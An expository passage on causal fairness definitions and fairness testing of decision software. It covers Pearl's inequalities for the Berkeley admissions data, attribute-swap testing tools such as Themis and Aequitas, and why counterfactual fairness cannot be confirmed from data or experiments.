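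If the data had failed the test, these assumptions would imply that sex had a direct effect. Passing the test does not rule out a direct effect, because sex can affect individual decisions even when the rates are equal.

The statistician William Kruskal put a more serious objection to Bickel at the time. Some hidden cause, such as the applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. Technical skill could do the same. If women applied to engineering only when they were exceptionally good at it, while men applied more freely, the women in the pool would be better qualified on average. Equal admission rates would then suggest that the department was discriminating against them.

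Bhadane and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis, allowing for a hidden cause of this kind. They still assume that nothing hidden affects both sex and either of the other variables, and that the way people came to be in the data introduced no bias. The absence of a direct effect no longer implies equal rates within departments, but it does imply a set of inequalities that Pearl derived in 1995. For every department d,

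P(applies to d and gets in | man) + P(applies to d and does not get in | woman) ≤ 1

and the same holds with the sexes exchanged. To see why, suppose that sex has no direct effect. Then each person is either someone d would admit or someone d would turn down, whether they are a man or a woman. The proportions of these two types are the same in both sexes and add up to 1. The men who applied to d and got in are all of the type that d would admit, and the women who applied and did not get in are all of the other type. So the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

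Bhadane and colleagues tested these inequalities on the six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities that were plausible given the data, and none violated an inequality. They conclude that the data are not enough to determine whether the admissions were fair. They also prove that several versions of "no direct effect", stated in terms of arrows, interventions or counterfactuals, all lead to this test.

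However, the test had little chance of finding discrimination. All the sums in the data were below 0.4. A department's two sums add up to the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did, so these two shares always totaled less than 0.8. Even a department that admitted every man and rejected every woman would have satisfied the inequalities. An analysis that allows for any hidden cause can detect discrimination only in a department that attracts a very large share of the applicants.

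The conclusion depends on that assumption in a second dataset, which covers 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university. In it, 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women graduated with distinction, and the difference remained within academic fields. Bhadane and colleagues' analysis implies that the process was unfair if there are no hidden causes. If there may be a hidden cause of both field and distinction, the data again cannot settle whether the process was fair.

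### Equal outcomes instead of equal probabilities

Chockler and Halpern call a system fair if changing the sensitive attributes, while holding a set of allowed inputs fixed, never changes anyone's decision. It is not enough for the probability of the decision to stay the same. They have in mind a regulator who certifies a bank's lending program. The bank discloses every input and how it calculates that input from the applicant's data, and the regulator can run the program on any inputs. The regulator also decides which inputs, such as salary, to allow despite their correlation with a sensitive attribute. They see no need for probabilities here because the bank knows all of its program's inputs, whereas the other definitions rely on background variables that nobody observes.

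Program Q fails this test, since it would refuse the applicant with a score of 55 if A changed to 1 and the score stayed the same. Program P passes because it never reads A. It would pass even if the score were not an allowed input, because the bank's system has no equation linking A to the score, so changing A in the bank's records would not change the score. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a check for proxies, which requires that the inputs the regulator has not allowed give almost no information about the sensitive attributes beyond what the allowed inputs give. The score gives a good deal of information about A, so the regulator can certify P only by allowing the score.

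A bank that is allowed to use salary as an input could still use it to discriminate by sex. It could replace the last digit of each salary with 0 for men and 1 for women, so that 87,325 became 87,320 or 87,321, and then base its decisions entirely on that digit. The regulator therefore has to know how the bank calculates its inputs.

Allowing an input can also make a fair system unfair. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, and the program approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so everyone gets a loan. But if salary is an allowed input, the regulator must hold a woman's salary at "low" while changing her sex to male. Her impulsivity becomes high, and the program refuses her. As in Program Q, two effects had cancelled each other, and allowing one of them left the other to change the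 decision.

Checking a program for every possible applicant may take far too long, because the number of possible applicants grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Checking it for one actual applicant only requires trying the other values of the sensitive attributes, so Chockler and Halpern expect regulators to check a large sample of real applicants.

### What each definition requires

| Definition | Causal graph | Equations | Permitted or forbidden routes | Population data |
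|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Yes | Yes, in general | No list needed | To fit the equations |
| No unresolved discrimination | Yes | No | Resolving variables | No |
| No proxy discrimination | Yes | Only if the effect is not identifiable | Proxies | Usually |
| Path-specific fairness | Yes | Only if the effect is not identifiable | Forbidden paths | Yes |
| Limits on average direct, indirect and spurious effects | Only which variables are confounders and which are mediators | No | Whatever business necessity covers | Yes |
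| Chockler and Halpern's definition | No | Only the bank's rules for calculating inputs | Allowed inputs | For the proxy check |

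## Testing software by changing only the protected attribute

Most of the definitions above require some knowledge of how a protected attribute affects people's other features. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination*, proposed one that a tester can check with little more than a working copy of the program. Under their definition, software is fair with respect to A if changing only A in an input never changes the output. For example, a program that recommends prison sentences would be fair with respect to race if changing only the race in a defendant's record never changed the recommendation.

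In an attribute-swap test, the tester runs the program on a record, changes only the protected attribute A, runs it again and compares the two outputs. Galhotra and colleagues call their definition "causal fairness", and many testing researchers have adopted the phrase. The name is confusing because the definition requires no causal model of the people in the records.

### An experiment on the program

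An attribute swap is a causal experiment on the program, not the applicant. Unlike a doctor treating a patient, a tester can repeat the experiment with the treatment reversed, because processing one application doesn't affect how the program processes the next. If the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, any difference between the two outputs must come from A. There is no confounding, because the tester sets every field. The tester also doesn't need a theory of how applicants get their credit scores, because the test holds the score fixed.

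The swap also avoids the oracle problem, because a tester can check whether the two outputs match without knowing whether a particular applicant deserves a loan. Chen and colleagues classify the requirement that the outputs match as a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs from different runs should be related. For example, sin(x) = sin(π − x), so a program that returns different values for 0.7 and π − 0.7 has a bug, and a tester can find it without knowing the sine of 0.7. Tests of this kind miss any error that affects both outputs equally, so a lending program that refused everybody would pass.

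Some programs return a number or a ranking instead of a yes or no. For these, Galhotra and colleagues let the tester define a distance between outputs, which takes some knowledge of the field. Their example is a travel site that steered Apple users to more expensive hotels. To test it, someone has to judge how different two lists of hotels are. They also say that discrimination, as they define it, is not necessarily bad, since a program that identifies pictures of cats should discriminate against dogs. The tester therefore chooses which attributes should make no difference.

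### The causal discrimination score

The causal discrimination score is the share of possible inputs that fail the swap:

score = (inputs whose output changes for at least one other value of A) ÷ (all possible inputs)

Galhotra and colleagues compare it with a group discrimination score, the gap between the highest and lowest rates of favourable decisions among the groups. If a bank lends to 65% of purple applicants and 23% of green ones, its group score is 42%. They object that a bank could have a group score of zero and still treat the two groups differently, for example by approving a random 30% of its purple applicants and the 30% of its green applicants with the most savings.

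The causal score weights every possible input equally, however rare the people who match it may be. A company that cares only about its own customers can instead calculate either score on a sample of them. Galhotra and colleagues call the result "apparent" discrimination.

Scores for different attributes are hard to compare. An input fails if even one value of A changes the output, so an attribute with forty possible values has many more chances to produce a failure than one with two.

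### How Themis works

Most software has too many possible inputs to test them all, so Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a tool that estimates the score from a sample. The user supplies the program, a confidence level, an acceptable margin of error and a schema listing the input fields and the values each can take. Themis then repeats the following steps.

1. Pick a random value for every field and run the program.
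2. Run the program on the other versions of this input that differ only in the attributes under test, stopping at the first one that changes the output.
3. Update p, the share of inputs so far whose output has changed.
4. After a minimum number of inputs, calculate the margin of error, and stop if it is small enough.

The margin of error is

z √(p(1 − p) / r)

where r is the number of inputs so far and z depends on the confidence level (about 2.58 for 99%). Suppose the user wants a margin of 5 percentage points with 99% confidence. If a fifth of inputs fail, about 425 of them are enough. The worst case is when half of them fail, and then Themis needs about 665. These numbers don't depend on how many possible inputs there are, which is why sampling works even for programs with dozens of fields.

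The formula is less reliable when failures are rare. If no input has failed by the time Themis reaches the minimum number of inputs, p is zero, so the calculated margin is also zero and Themis stops. But 100 inputs without a failure could still occur if the true score were 3%. A reported score of zero is therefore weaker evidence than the stated confidence level suggests.

Themis also stores the output for every input it has tried. It can then reuse those outputs to calculate the group and causal scores for several attributes, instead of running the software again on the same inputs.

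A user may not know which attributes to test, so Themis can also look for every set of attributes whose score exceeds some threshold. A program with 20 input fields has more than a million such sets to check, but Themis can skip many of them because adding an attribute to a set never lowers the score. If changing an applicant's race is enough to change the decision, it is still enough when the tester may also change age. So once the score for race alone exceeds the threshold, Themis need not test any other set that includes race.

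In one experiment, this pruning reduced the number of tests for the causal score by a factor of 148 on average, with a range of 1.2 to 735. Pruning helps most with programs that discriminate heavily, because Themis finds small sets above the threshold early and can skip every larger set that contains them.

### What Themis found in 2017

Galhotra and colleagues tried Themis on 20 program instances, made by training eight systems on two public datasets. The programs trained on US census data predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and those trained on German credit records predicted whether a person was a good credit risk. Twelve instances used published methods for avoiding discrimination, eight by gender and four by race. The other eight used ordinary machine learning.

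A decision tree that was supposed to avoid gender discrimination had a group score of 0.52% for gender but a causal score of 11.27%. Gender has two values in the census data, so these figures imply that roughly 5.9% of inputs would get the better prediction only with one gender, and roughly 5.4% only with the other. These two percentages nearly cancel in the group score. The same tree had a causal score of 38.40% for race, which it had not been designed to ignore. A classifier that was supposed to avoid race discrimination had causal scores of 0.08% for race and 34.50% for gender.

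Except for logistic regression, the ordinary programs typically discriminated less than those designed to be fair. Galhotra and colleagues concluded that the fairness methods of the time were insufficient, partly because their designers had targeted a version of the group score.

Some of the figures need careful interpretation. Galhotra and colleagues describe the 11% as a share of individuals, but Themis drew its inputs at random from the schema, so the 11% is a share of possible records, many of which may not match any real person. The highest score in the study, 98.1%, was for changing country and race together, and the census data has dozens of countries to swap between. The German records combine gender and marital status in one field, so changing "gender" there can change both.

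Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the causal score is never lower than the group score, yet for logistic regression on the credit data, they estimated a causal score of 2.41% for gender and a group score of 3.94%, probably because of sampling error. Sampling error is much less likely to explain the gap between 0.52% and 11.27%.

### The swap on Programs P and Q

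Suppose the schema for the invented lender allows A to be 0 or 1 and the credit score to be any whole number from 30 to 79. Program P approves applicants with a score of 60 or above regardless of A, so changing A never changes its decision and its causal discrimination score is 0%. Program Q approves applicants with A = 0 from a score of 53, but applicants with A = 1 only from 63. Its decision depends on A for the ten scores from 53 to 62, out of 50 possible scores, so its causal discrimination score is 20%.

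| | Attribute swap | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Program P | Passes: 0% of inputs change | Fails: 48% of applicants would get a different decision |
| Program Q | Fails: 20% of inputs change | Passes: no applicant would get a different decision |

So each test passes the program that the other fails. For the applicant with A = 0 and a score of 55, swapping only A leaves the score at 55, and Q refuses the applicant. The counterfactual used in counterfactual fairness raises the score to 65, and Q approves the applicant.

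Q's 20% depends on the schema as well as the program. If the schema allowed every score from 0 to 100, the same ten scores would make up about 10% of the inputs. Among the lender's actual applicants, assuming equal numbers in each group, about 46% would fail the swap, because their scores cluster around the two thresholds.

Random inputs can also mislead a tester about group differences. In the schema, both groups have the same spread of scores, so Themis would report a group score of 0% for P and 20% for Q. Among the lender's actual applicants, the gap is 48 percentage points for P and zero for Q. The tester would have to run the programs on real applicants to measure these gaps.

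The example also suggests another way to read the 2017 results. A designer who wants equal approval rates may achieve them by letting the program adjust for A, as Q does, and that program will then fail the swap. A high causal score in a program with fairness built in may therefore result from a deliberate correction. As with Q, the swap doesn't show whether that correction is justified.

### Why leaving out the field guarantees a pass

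The swap measures the direct effect of an input field. For applicants with A = 0, swapping A would change 27% of Q's decisions, which equals the direct effect in the earlier breakdown of Q. Effects that run through the credit score don't appear, because the tester holds the score fixed.

Unlike the average direct effect, the swap counts changes in both directions. It would therefore detect a problem at the company that preferred men among younger applicants and women among older ones, even though the company's average direct effect was zero. The swap is also a sensible check for disparate treatment.

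A program that never receives the protected attribute A always passes this test, because the two records in each pair give it identical inputs. Conversely, if a deterministic program passes for every possible input, deleting A from its inputs would not change any decision. A perfect score therefore shows only that the program behaves as if it did not receive A.

Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, acknowledge that a program can still infer ethnicity from an applicant's address, and say this makes systematic testing critical. But their proposed tests also change only the protected attribute, so they could not detect this problem in a program with no field for ethnicity.

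In practice, software can be unfair without using the protected attribute. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chakraborty and colleagues removed the protected attribute from the data and found that the resulting software was about as unfair as before. They also describe how Amazon's same-day delivery left out neighbourhoods with many Black residents in 2016. The software used postcodes but not race.

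Galhotra and colleagues cite Amazon as a company that Themis could have helped, but the causal score would not have helped, because there was no race field to swap. A tester could have found the problem by adding each neighbourhood's racial make-up to real delivery data and comparing the groups. This is essentially the older group method, which Themis also offers.

Chockler and Halpern's definition addresses this weakness with a separate check for proxies. Without that check, a developer whose program fails the swap test could pass it by deleting the protected field. Deleting the field from Program Q would make it approve on the score alone, much like Program P.

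### Can counterfactual fairness miss discrimination that the swap finds?

Galhotra and colleagues argue that counterfactual fairness can miss some discrimination. They say it compares the distribution of outputs between populations, so if a bank favoured some purple applicants and treated other, similar purple applicants worse, the better and worse treatment could cancel out.

Equal overall approval rates do not establish counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues define it at the individual level, so their equation has to hold separately for every combination of features and protected attribute. Suppose colour has no effect on credit scores, and a bank approves purple applicants and refuses green ones at a score of 55 but does the reverse at 70. The overall approval rates might well be equal, but counterfactual fairness still fails at 55, and the opposite treatment at 70 does not offset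 that failure.

If a program of the kind Themis tests is counterfactually fair, a change of colour cannot help some people with a given record and hurt others, even if their background variables differ. Such a program is deterministic and reads only the record, so the probability of approval for that record in the actual world is either 0 or 1. Counterfactual fairness requires the same probability in the counterfactual world. If everyone with the record gets a loan in the actual world, everyone with it must also get one in the counterfactual world.

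The argument does not cover programs that make random choices, such as the coin-tossing lender, who is counterfactually fair. The swap gives a misleading result here too, because about half of all pairs would get different outputs. A tester would report a causal discrimination score of about 50% for a lender who ignores A.

The objection does apply to the weaker requirement that compares the approval rate if everyone had A = 0 with the rate if everyone had A = 1. Counterfactual fairness allows effects to cancel only within a person, as they do in Program Q. So swapping A does reveal something in Q that counterfactual fairness permits, but not for the reason Galhotra and colleagues give.

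### Searching for failures

Themis estimates how often a program fails, but developers who want to repair the program also need examples of failures, preferably thousands. Random testing collects these slowly. If 1% of inputs fail, 500 random inputs will almost certainly include at least one failure, but on average they will include only five.

Udeshi and colleagues built Aequitas, the first of a series of tools that search in two phases. The global phase searches the whole range of inputs for failures, and the local phase then searches for more failures close to those. The local phase relies on most programs of this kind treating nearly identical inputs alike. If changing the protected attribute changes the output for a person aged 40 who works 38 hours a week, it probably does the same for a person aged 41 with the same hours.

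In its global phase, Aequitas picks random inputs and tries every value of A. In the local phase, it takes an input that failed, raises or lowers one of the other fields by 1, and tries every value of A again. The most advanced version tracks which fields and directions have produced failures and gradually chooses them more often.

Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers on census data, with gender as the protected attribute. One of them, Fair SVM, was designed to be fair. When the advanced version of Aequitas generated inputs for Fair SVM, 70% failed the swap, compared with 3.45% in random testing. The 70% measures how well the search works, not how unfair the program is. Udeshi and colleagues estimated the program's unfairness by random sampling, and found that about 3.9% of all possible inputs failed. The figure for an ordinary SVM was 0.33%, so here too the program designed to be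 fair did worse on the swap.

Later tools replaced the random steps with more directed ones. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces ADF, a tool for testing neural networks. ADF uses gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each field. Its global phase starts from real records and changes fields other than the protected attribute to push the predictions for a record and its swapped copy further apart. In the paper's toy example, the output responds most strongly to the first field, so ADF adds 1 to that field and tries the swap again. The local phase starts from records that already fail and uses gradients to find changes that barely affect the output, so the changed records will probably fail too.

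ADF generated about 24 times as many failures as Aequitas on tabular data. It also works on text, where the swap replaces a word such as a nationality. However, the tester needs access to the network's internals to calculate the gradients.

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022), by Chen and colleagues, describes ExpGA, a method that does not need that access. ExpGA first uses methods for explaining a program's decisions to choose records that are likely to fail after a small change. It then applies a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising records.

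### More realistic inputs

A search that changes fields freely can produce absurd records. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan to a ten-year-old. A program's behaviour on such records may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

Their tool, also called Latent Imitator, uses a generative adversarial network. This is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them can turn lists of random numbers into realistic records. The tool generates a million records, runs the program on them, and finds a flat boundary that roughly separates the lists of numbers that lead to approval from those that lead to refusal. If z is one of these lists, the boundary consists of the points where w·z + b = 0, with w scaled to length 1. The tool then moves each list straight to the boundary in one step:

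z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w

It also tries a point slightly to either side, in case the program's true boundary is not flat. The network turns these points back into records, and the tool applies the swap. Records near the boundary are good candidates because a small change can flip the program's decision.

Xiao and colleagues compared the tools on neural networks, giving each up to an hour. The table shows the average number of failing records that four of the tools found.

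| Tool | Census data, gender | Census data, race | Credit data, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 3,484 | 3,393 | 1,671 |
| ADF | 11,540 | 11,827 | 4,842 |
| ExpGA | 40,877 | 4,215 | 158,687 |
| Latent Imitator | 86,065 | 132,018 | 164,569 |

Each tool tested the same networks, so a large number of failures is not evidence that a program is especially unfair. To compare two programs, a tester needs to know what share of inputs from a defined population fail.

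On the measure Xiao and colleagues used, Latent Imitator's records resembled the original data about 20% more closely on average than the other tools' records did. But this realism applies to the record before the swap, because the tool still creates the second record by changing A alone. For example, the census data has a field for family relationships whose values include "husband" and "wife", and a swap from male to female leaves "husband" in place. Later tools such as CausalFT try to repair inputs like this.

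Xiao and colleagues checked whether the protected attributes in their four datasets were related to the other fields. The average correlations were between 0.05 and 0.10, so they concluded there was no significant relationship. If A affected no other feature, the swapped record would be the same as the counterfactual one, and the swap would test counterfactual fairness. But the average over many fields can be low even when one of them is strongly correlated with A, as the example of husbands and wives shows.

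### Retraining on the failures

These failures are mainly useful for retraining the program. Udeshi and colleagues add some of them to the training data, re-estimate the share of inputs that fail, and repeat for as long as that share falls. For Fair SVM, it fell from about 3.9% to 2.9%. The largest reduction among their six classifiers was 94%.

Ignoring A is the surest way to pass the swap, so a program that improves in this way may just be getting closer to Program P. The results for Latent Imitator are consistent with this. After retraining, the share of random inputs that failed the swap fell by about 46%, but the gap between groups in favourable predictions fell by only about 10%. One would expect this if most of the gap came from other fields, though Xiao and colleagues did not test that explanation.

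None of these tools can show that a program has no failures left. Chen and colleagues describe how Sharma and Wehrheim instead approximate the program with a simpler model, translate that model into logical formulas, and use a solver to search for an input whose output changes when only the protected attribute is changed. If the solver finds none, this proves fairness only for the approximation.

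### Which definition testers use

Chen and colleagues' survey, which covers papers up to the spring of 2023, lists the fairness definitions behind about 50 methods for generating test inputs. Roughly two-thirds of the methods use the attribute swap, alone or with a group measure. Only eight are listed under counterfactual fairness. One reason may be that the swap is easier to carry out, as the survey's comparison of the two definitions suggests.

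Even eight may be an overestimate. Only one of these methods, by Haffar and colleagues, works on tabular data such as loan applications. It looks for the smallest change to a record that would reverse the decision, and treats the program as unfair if that change includes a protected attribute. It does not work out what else about the person would have been different. So none of the methods in the survey seems able to take an applicant with A = 0 and a score of 55 and produce the version of that applicant with A = 1 and a score of 65.

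Most of the other seven methods change words in a text, much as testers now do with prompts for language models. Chen and colleagues describe only one of the eight as using a causal graph, and it generates images. Dash and colleagues designed it for cases such as chest scans, where a patient's age affects the relative size of the organs, so a realistic change of age has to alter the organs too.

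## Why neither data nor experiments can confirm counterfactual fairness

For the applicant with A = 0 and a score of 55, the counterfactual score of 65 comes from the equation X = 50 + 10A + U. A tester can check part of this equation by comparing the two groups' average scores, which differ by ten points. If nothing confounds A and X, that difference is the average effect of A. But the equation also assumes that each applicant would keep the same U if A changed, so someone five points above the average for one group would have been five points above the average for the other. No data can confirm this assumption, and Program Q's counterfactual fairness depends on it.

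### Two models that agree on all the data

Suppose that two background variables, U₀ and U₁, take the place of U:

X = 50 + U₀ if A = 0  
X = 60 + U₁ if A = 1

U₀ and U₁ are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, like U, and both are independent of A. Their correlation, ρ, can be anything from −1 to 1. If ρ = 1, U₀ and U₁ are always equal, and the model is the same as the original. Silva uses an example of this form to show how much a counterfactual can depend on a number that nobody can measure.

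Every applicant has both a U₀ and a U₁, but the recorded score reflects U₀ only if A = 0 and U₁ only if A = 1. The lender's records therefore look the same whatever ρ is, with scores averaging 50 in one group and 60 in the other and a standard deviation of 5 in both.

Experiments would also give the same results whatever the value of ρ. If researchers could set A to 1 for everyone, the scores would be 60 + U₁, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. If they set A to 0, the average would be 50, with the same standard deviation. Changing people's scores directly would not affect A. To learn about ρ, the researchers would have to see the same person's score under both values of A at once.

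But ρ matters a great deal for the applicant with a score of 55, whose U₀ is 5. Given U₀ = 5, U₁ has a normal distribution with mean 5ρ and standard deviation 5√(1 − ρ²). With A = 1, Program Q would approve the applicant if 60 + U₁ − 10 ≥ 53, that is, if U₁ ≥ 3.

If ρ = 1, then U₁ is also 5, the score would have been 65, and Q would certainly approve. If ρ = 0, U₀ does not help predict U₁, and Q would approve with probability 27%. If ρ = −1, then U₁ is −5, the score would have been 55 again, and Q would subtract ten points and refuse. The table also gives the results for Program P and for the applicants as a whole.

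| | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Q would approve this applicant with A = 1 | 100% | 75% | 27% | 0% |
| Chance that P would approve this applicant with A = 1 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of all applicants for whom Q's decision depends on A | 0% | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| Share of all applicants for whom P's decision depends on A | 48% | 48% | 50% | 52% |

In the actual world, Q approves this applicant and P refuses. With ρ = −1, Q therefore treats the applicant differently in the two worlds and P does not, the opposite of the result with ρ = 1. P still fails overall for every value of ρ because of other applicants, and Q passes only if ρ is exactly 1.

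A value close to 1 is plausible if the same habits and circumstances raise people's scores in both groups, and a lower value is plausible if employers and lenders reward different things in each group. A negative value is also possible, since a trait such as assertiveness might help members of one group at work and harm members of the other.

More detailed records could narrow the range. If features unaffected by A explained 80% of the variation in scores in each group, and did so in the same way, ρ would have to be at least 0.6. But the same problem would remain for the other 20%, and Q would still be counterfactually fair only if ρ were exactly 1.

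The problem arises with any distribution of scores, not just normal ones. Loftus and colleagues point out that one can write any distribution as an equation that takes a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the score at that percentile. One model might give a person the same percentile under both values of A. Another might reverse everyone's rank, so that a person at the 84th percentile under A = 0 would be at the 16th under A = 1. Both models would give each group the right distribution of scores.

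In the lending example, ρ = 1 keeps everyone's rank the same. A score of 55 in the group with A = 0 has the same rank as a score of 65 in the group with A = 1, because each is higher than about 84% of the scores in its group. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) gives an example of a randomised trial in which the usual kind of equation preserves ranks between doses, but an analyst could match the outcomes differently without changing any prediction about observations or interventions. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) calls such a matching a counterfactual coupling and notes that definitions of counterfactual fairness depend on one.

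### Knowing the whole graph is not enough

Plečko and Bareinboim prove a general version of this result. When A affects the decision through a mediator, observational data cannot identify A's effect on the decision for a single person, or the average effect among people who share the same attribute and mediators. This is true even if the analyst knows the complete graph and there are no hidden common causes. Averages over a whole group, such as the direct and indirect effects described earlier, are identifiable under those conditions, but counterfactual fairness requires the average effect to be zero for every combination of attribute and features.

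The company described earlier illustrates the result. In the first model, an executive's bias cancels the value of women's better work, and each woman earns what she would have earned as a man. A second model has the same graph and the same distribution of data, but in it a person who is good at the job as a woman would have been bad at it as a man. A woman who performs one unit above the women's average would, as a man, have performed one unit below the men's average and earned two units less. The company is therefore counterfactually fair in the first model but not in the second.

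The proof starts by drawing the actual and counterfactual worlds in one diagram. For the lending example, with X′ as the score in the other world, part of the diagram is:

(A = 0) → X ← U → X′ ← (A = 1)

The two scores, X and X′, belong to the same person, so they share the background variables U. To predict X′ from X, an analyst therefore needs to know how the two vary together. But each score requires a different value of A, so no single experiment can produce both.

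In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) give an algorithm that takes a causal graph and a counterfactual question, and either returns a formula for the answer in terms of experimental results or reports failure. They prove that it fails only when no such formula exists. One cause of failure is a conflict like the one in the diagram, where variables share background causes but a common parent has different values for them. Plečko and Bareinboim show that this conflict arises whenever A affects the decision through a mediator. Since the algorithm can use the results of every possible experiment, their argument rules out confirming counterfactual fairness from experiments as well as from records.

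Some counterfactual questions can be answered. Shpitser and Pearl note that if a treatment is either given or not, an experiment can determine how the untreated people would have fared on average with the treatment. In the hospital example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug. In the records, 29% of patients take it and 74% of those survive, so patients who take the drug and survive make up 21.5% of all patients. The remaining 3.5% of the 25% must come from the 71% who went without the drug, so about 5% of the untreated patients would have survived with it.

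No experiment can answer the earlier question of whether the drug would have saved the untreated patients who died, because it asks about patients selected by what happened after the treatment was chosen. A tester who could experiment on A could find the average approval rate that applicants with A = 0 would have had with A = 1. But if the question is limited to applicants with A = 0 and a score of 55, it likewise selects people by something that A affects, and the answer depends on ρ.

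### Assumptions about individuals

When Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness, they acknowledged that even experiments on every variable generally cannot prove structural equations wrong, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They recommended testing whatever parts of a model can be tested and treating the rest as conjectures based on the best available knowledge. Someone who later measures a hidden variable may find that a conjecture was wrong.

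In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid argued that people should avoid reasoning with counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that people need counterfactual analysis to find out which counterfactual claims are testable and what further assumptions would make the others testable. They point out that data can answer every counterfactual question in a linear model, so in their view no such question is merely metaphysical for someone who can justify assuming linearity.

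This is a good defence of asking the question, but it doesn't help much with answering it. In the lending example, the linear model is the original equation, which has a single U for both values of A, so using it means assuming that ρ = 1. The data fit ρ = 0 equally well, so the justification would have to come from knowledge of how people acquire credit scores. Silva similarly points out that equations of this form look harmless but require the same error term to apply in every possible world. Silva shares Dawid's dislike of unnecessary counterfactuals but reports that even Dawid accepts that some problems need them.

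Requiring only that A have no effect on the average decision avoids claims about individuals, but as explained earlier, a program can satisfy that rule even though every decision depends on A. Kusner and colleagues point out that ruling this out in a particular case would itself require a counterfactual claim about individuals. Testers are left to settle for averages, make an assumption that they cannot check, or calculate the range of answers that the data allow, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* does.

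### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

If Rosenblatt and Witter were right that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, testers would not need to know ρ. One half of their argument holds under their stated condition that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute.

Under that condition, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. If the program is counterfactually fair, applicants with A = 0 and any given score would have had the same chance of approval with A = 1. This holds at every score, so the A = 0 group as a whole would have had the same approval rate with A = 1. Since the background variables have the same distribution in both groups, the rate the A = 0 group would have had with A = 1 is the actual approval rate of the A = 1 group, so the two groups must have equal approval rates.

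Silva accepts this half of the argument for the simple case, but notes that it does not cover programs that use a variable associated with A for other reasons, such as birthplace in the court example. It also does not cover the path-specific versions of the definition.

The other half of the argument is that a trivial modification makes any program with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter declare the program's output to be the person's background variable and define a new program that returns this variable. Changing A does not change a background variable, so the output stays the same, and they conclude that the new program is counterfactually fair.

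But this would work for any program with equal approval rates. For the lender who approves the top 27% of applicants with A = 0 and the bottom 27% of those with A = 1, Rosenblatt and Witter's method would treat "approved by this lender" as a fixed fact about each applicant, unrelated to A. Under the original equation for scores, though, the applicant with a score of 55 gets the loan only because A = 0. As Silva says, the method confuses a calculated quantity with a real cause of people's features.

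Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge part of this. They consider a setting in which they have a program but no causal model, and can build a model of their choice. They also cite earlier work by Nilforoshan and colleagues showing that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model. They thus concede most of what matters to a tester, who wants a model of how applicants really get their scores and can't pick one because it makes the program look fair.

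Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments also suggest that equal rates across groups don't determine how a predictor treats individuals. Using the law school data, they compared a version of Kusner and colleagues' knowledge-based predictor with two simple methods that adjust predictions to give each group the same distribution. All three came close to demographic parity. The two simple methods ranked a sample of 40 Black men in the same order, but the knowledge-based predictor ranked them very differently. Rosenblatt and Witter found it surprising that programs they considered fair under the same definitions could disagree so much about individuals, but this is less surprising if demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are different requirements.

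### What approval rates can refute

Under the valid half of the argument, unequal approval rates can still show that a program is not counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues had already noted in an appendix that some causal assumptions imply demographic parity, which data can contradict.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a more general condition that also allows for confounding. It uses the idea of a valid adjustment set, which is a set of features S such that

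P(D(a) = 1) = Σ_s P(D = 1 | A = a, S = s) × P(S = s)

where D is the decision, 1 means approval, and D(a) is the decision that the person would get with A = a. In terms of the graph, S must block every path between A and the decision that isn't causal. It must also leave out the variables on the causal paths from A to the decision, and anything that those variables affect. If A is unconfounded, S can be empty. In the court example, S could be birthplace.

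Fawkes and Evans prove that if a decision is counterfactually fair given a person's features, and those features include a valid adjustment set S, then the decision must be independent of A among people with the same S. A tester can therefore reject counterfactual fairness if all of the following hold:

- S is a valid adjustment set and is among the features in the definition.
- Both groups include people with the value of S in question.
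- The records are a representative sample of the population that the causal model describes.
- Among people with that value of S, approval rates differ between the groups by more than chance would explain.

The first condition comes from the theorem, and the others are what it takes to apply the theorem to real records.

In the lending example, A is unconfounded, so the tester can compare overall approval rates. Program P approves 2.3% of applicants with A = 0 and 50% of those with A = 1, so it is not counterfactually fair. The tester can conclude this without knowing ρ. The gap also means that P's decision depends on A for at least 48% of applicants, since applicants whose decision would stay the same cannot contribute to the gap. Program Q approves 27.4% of each group, so the test does not reject it. But as the earlier table showed, Q's decision could still depend on A for anywhere from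 0% to 55% of applicants.

The conclusion about P assumes no confounding. Suppose instead that A has no effect on scores, that everyone with A = 1 was born in one town and everyone with A = 0 in another, and that the ten-point difference in scores comes from birthplace. The records of A, scores and decisions would be the same as before. But changing A would not change anyone's score, so P would be counterfactually fair and Q would not. We could not compare the two groups within a birthplace, because everyone born in the same town has the same A. An experiment on A could distinguish this case from the original one, although it could not distinguish cases that differ only in ρ.

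An unrepresentative sample can also mislead the tester. Suppose ρ = 1, so Q is counterfactually fair, but people with A = 0 apply only if their score is at least 50. Q would then approve about 55% of applicants with A = 0 and 27% of those with A = 1. The gap would come from who applied, so the tester would be wrong to reject Q because of it.

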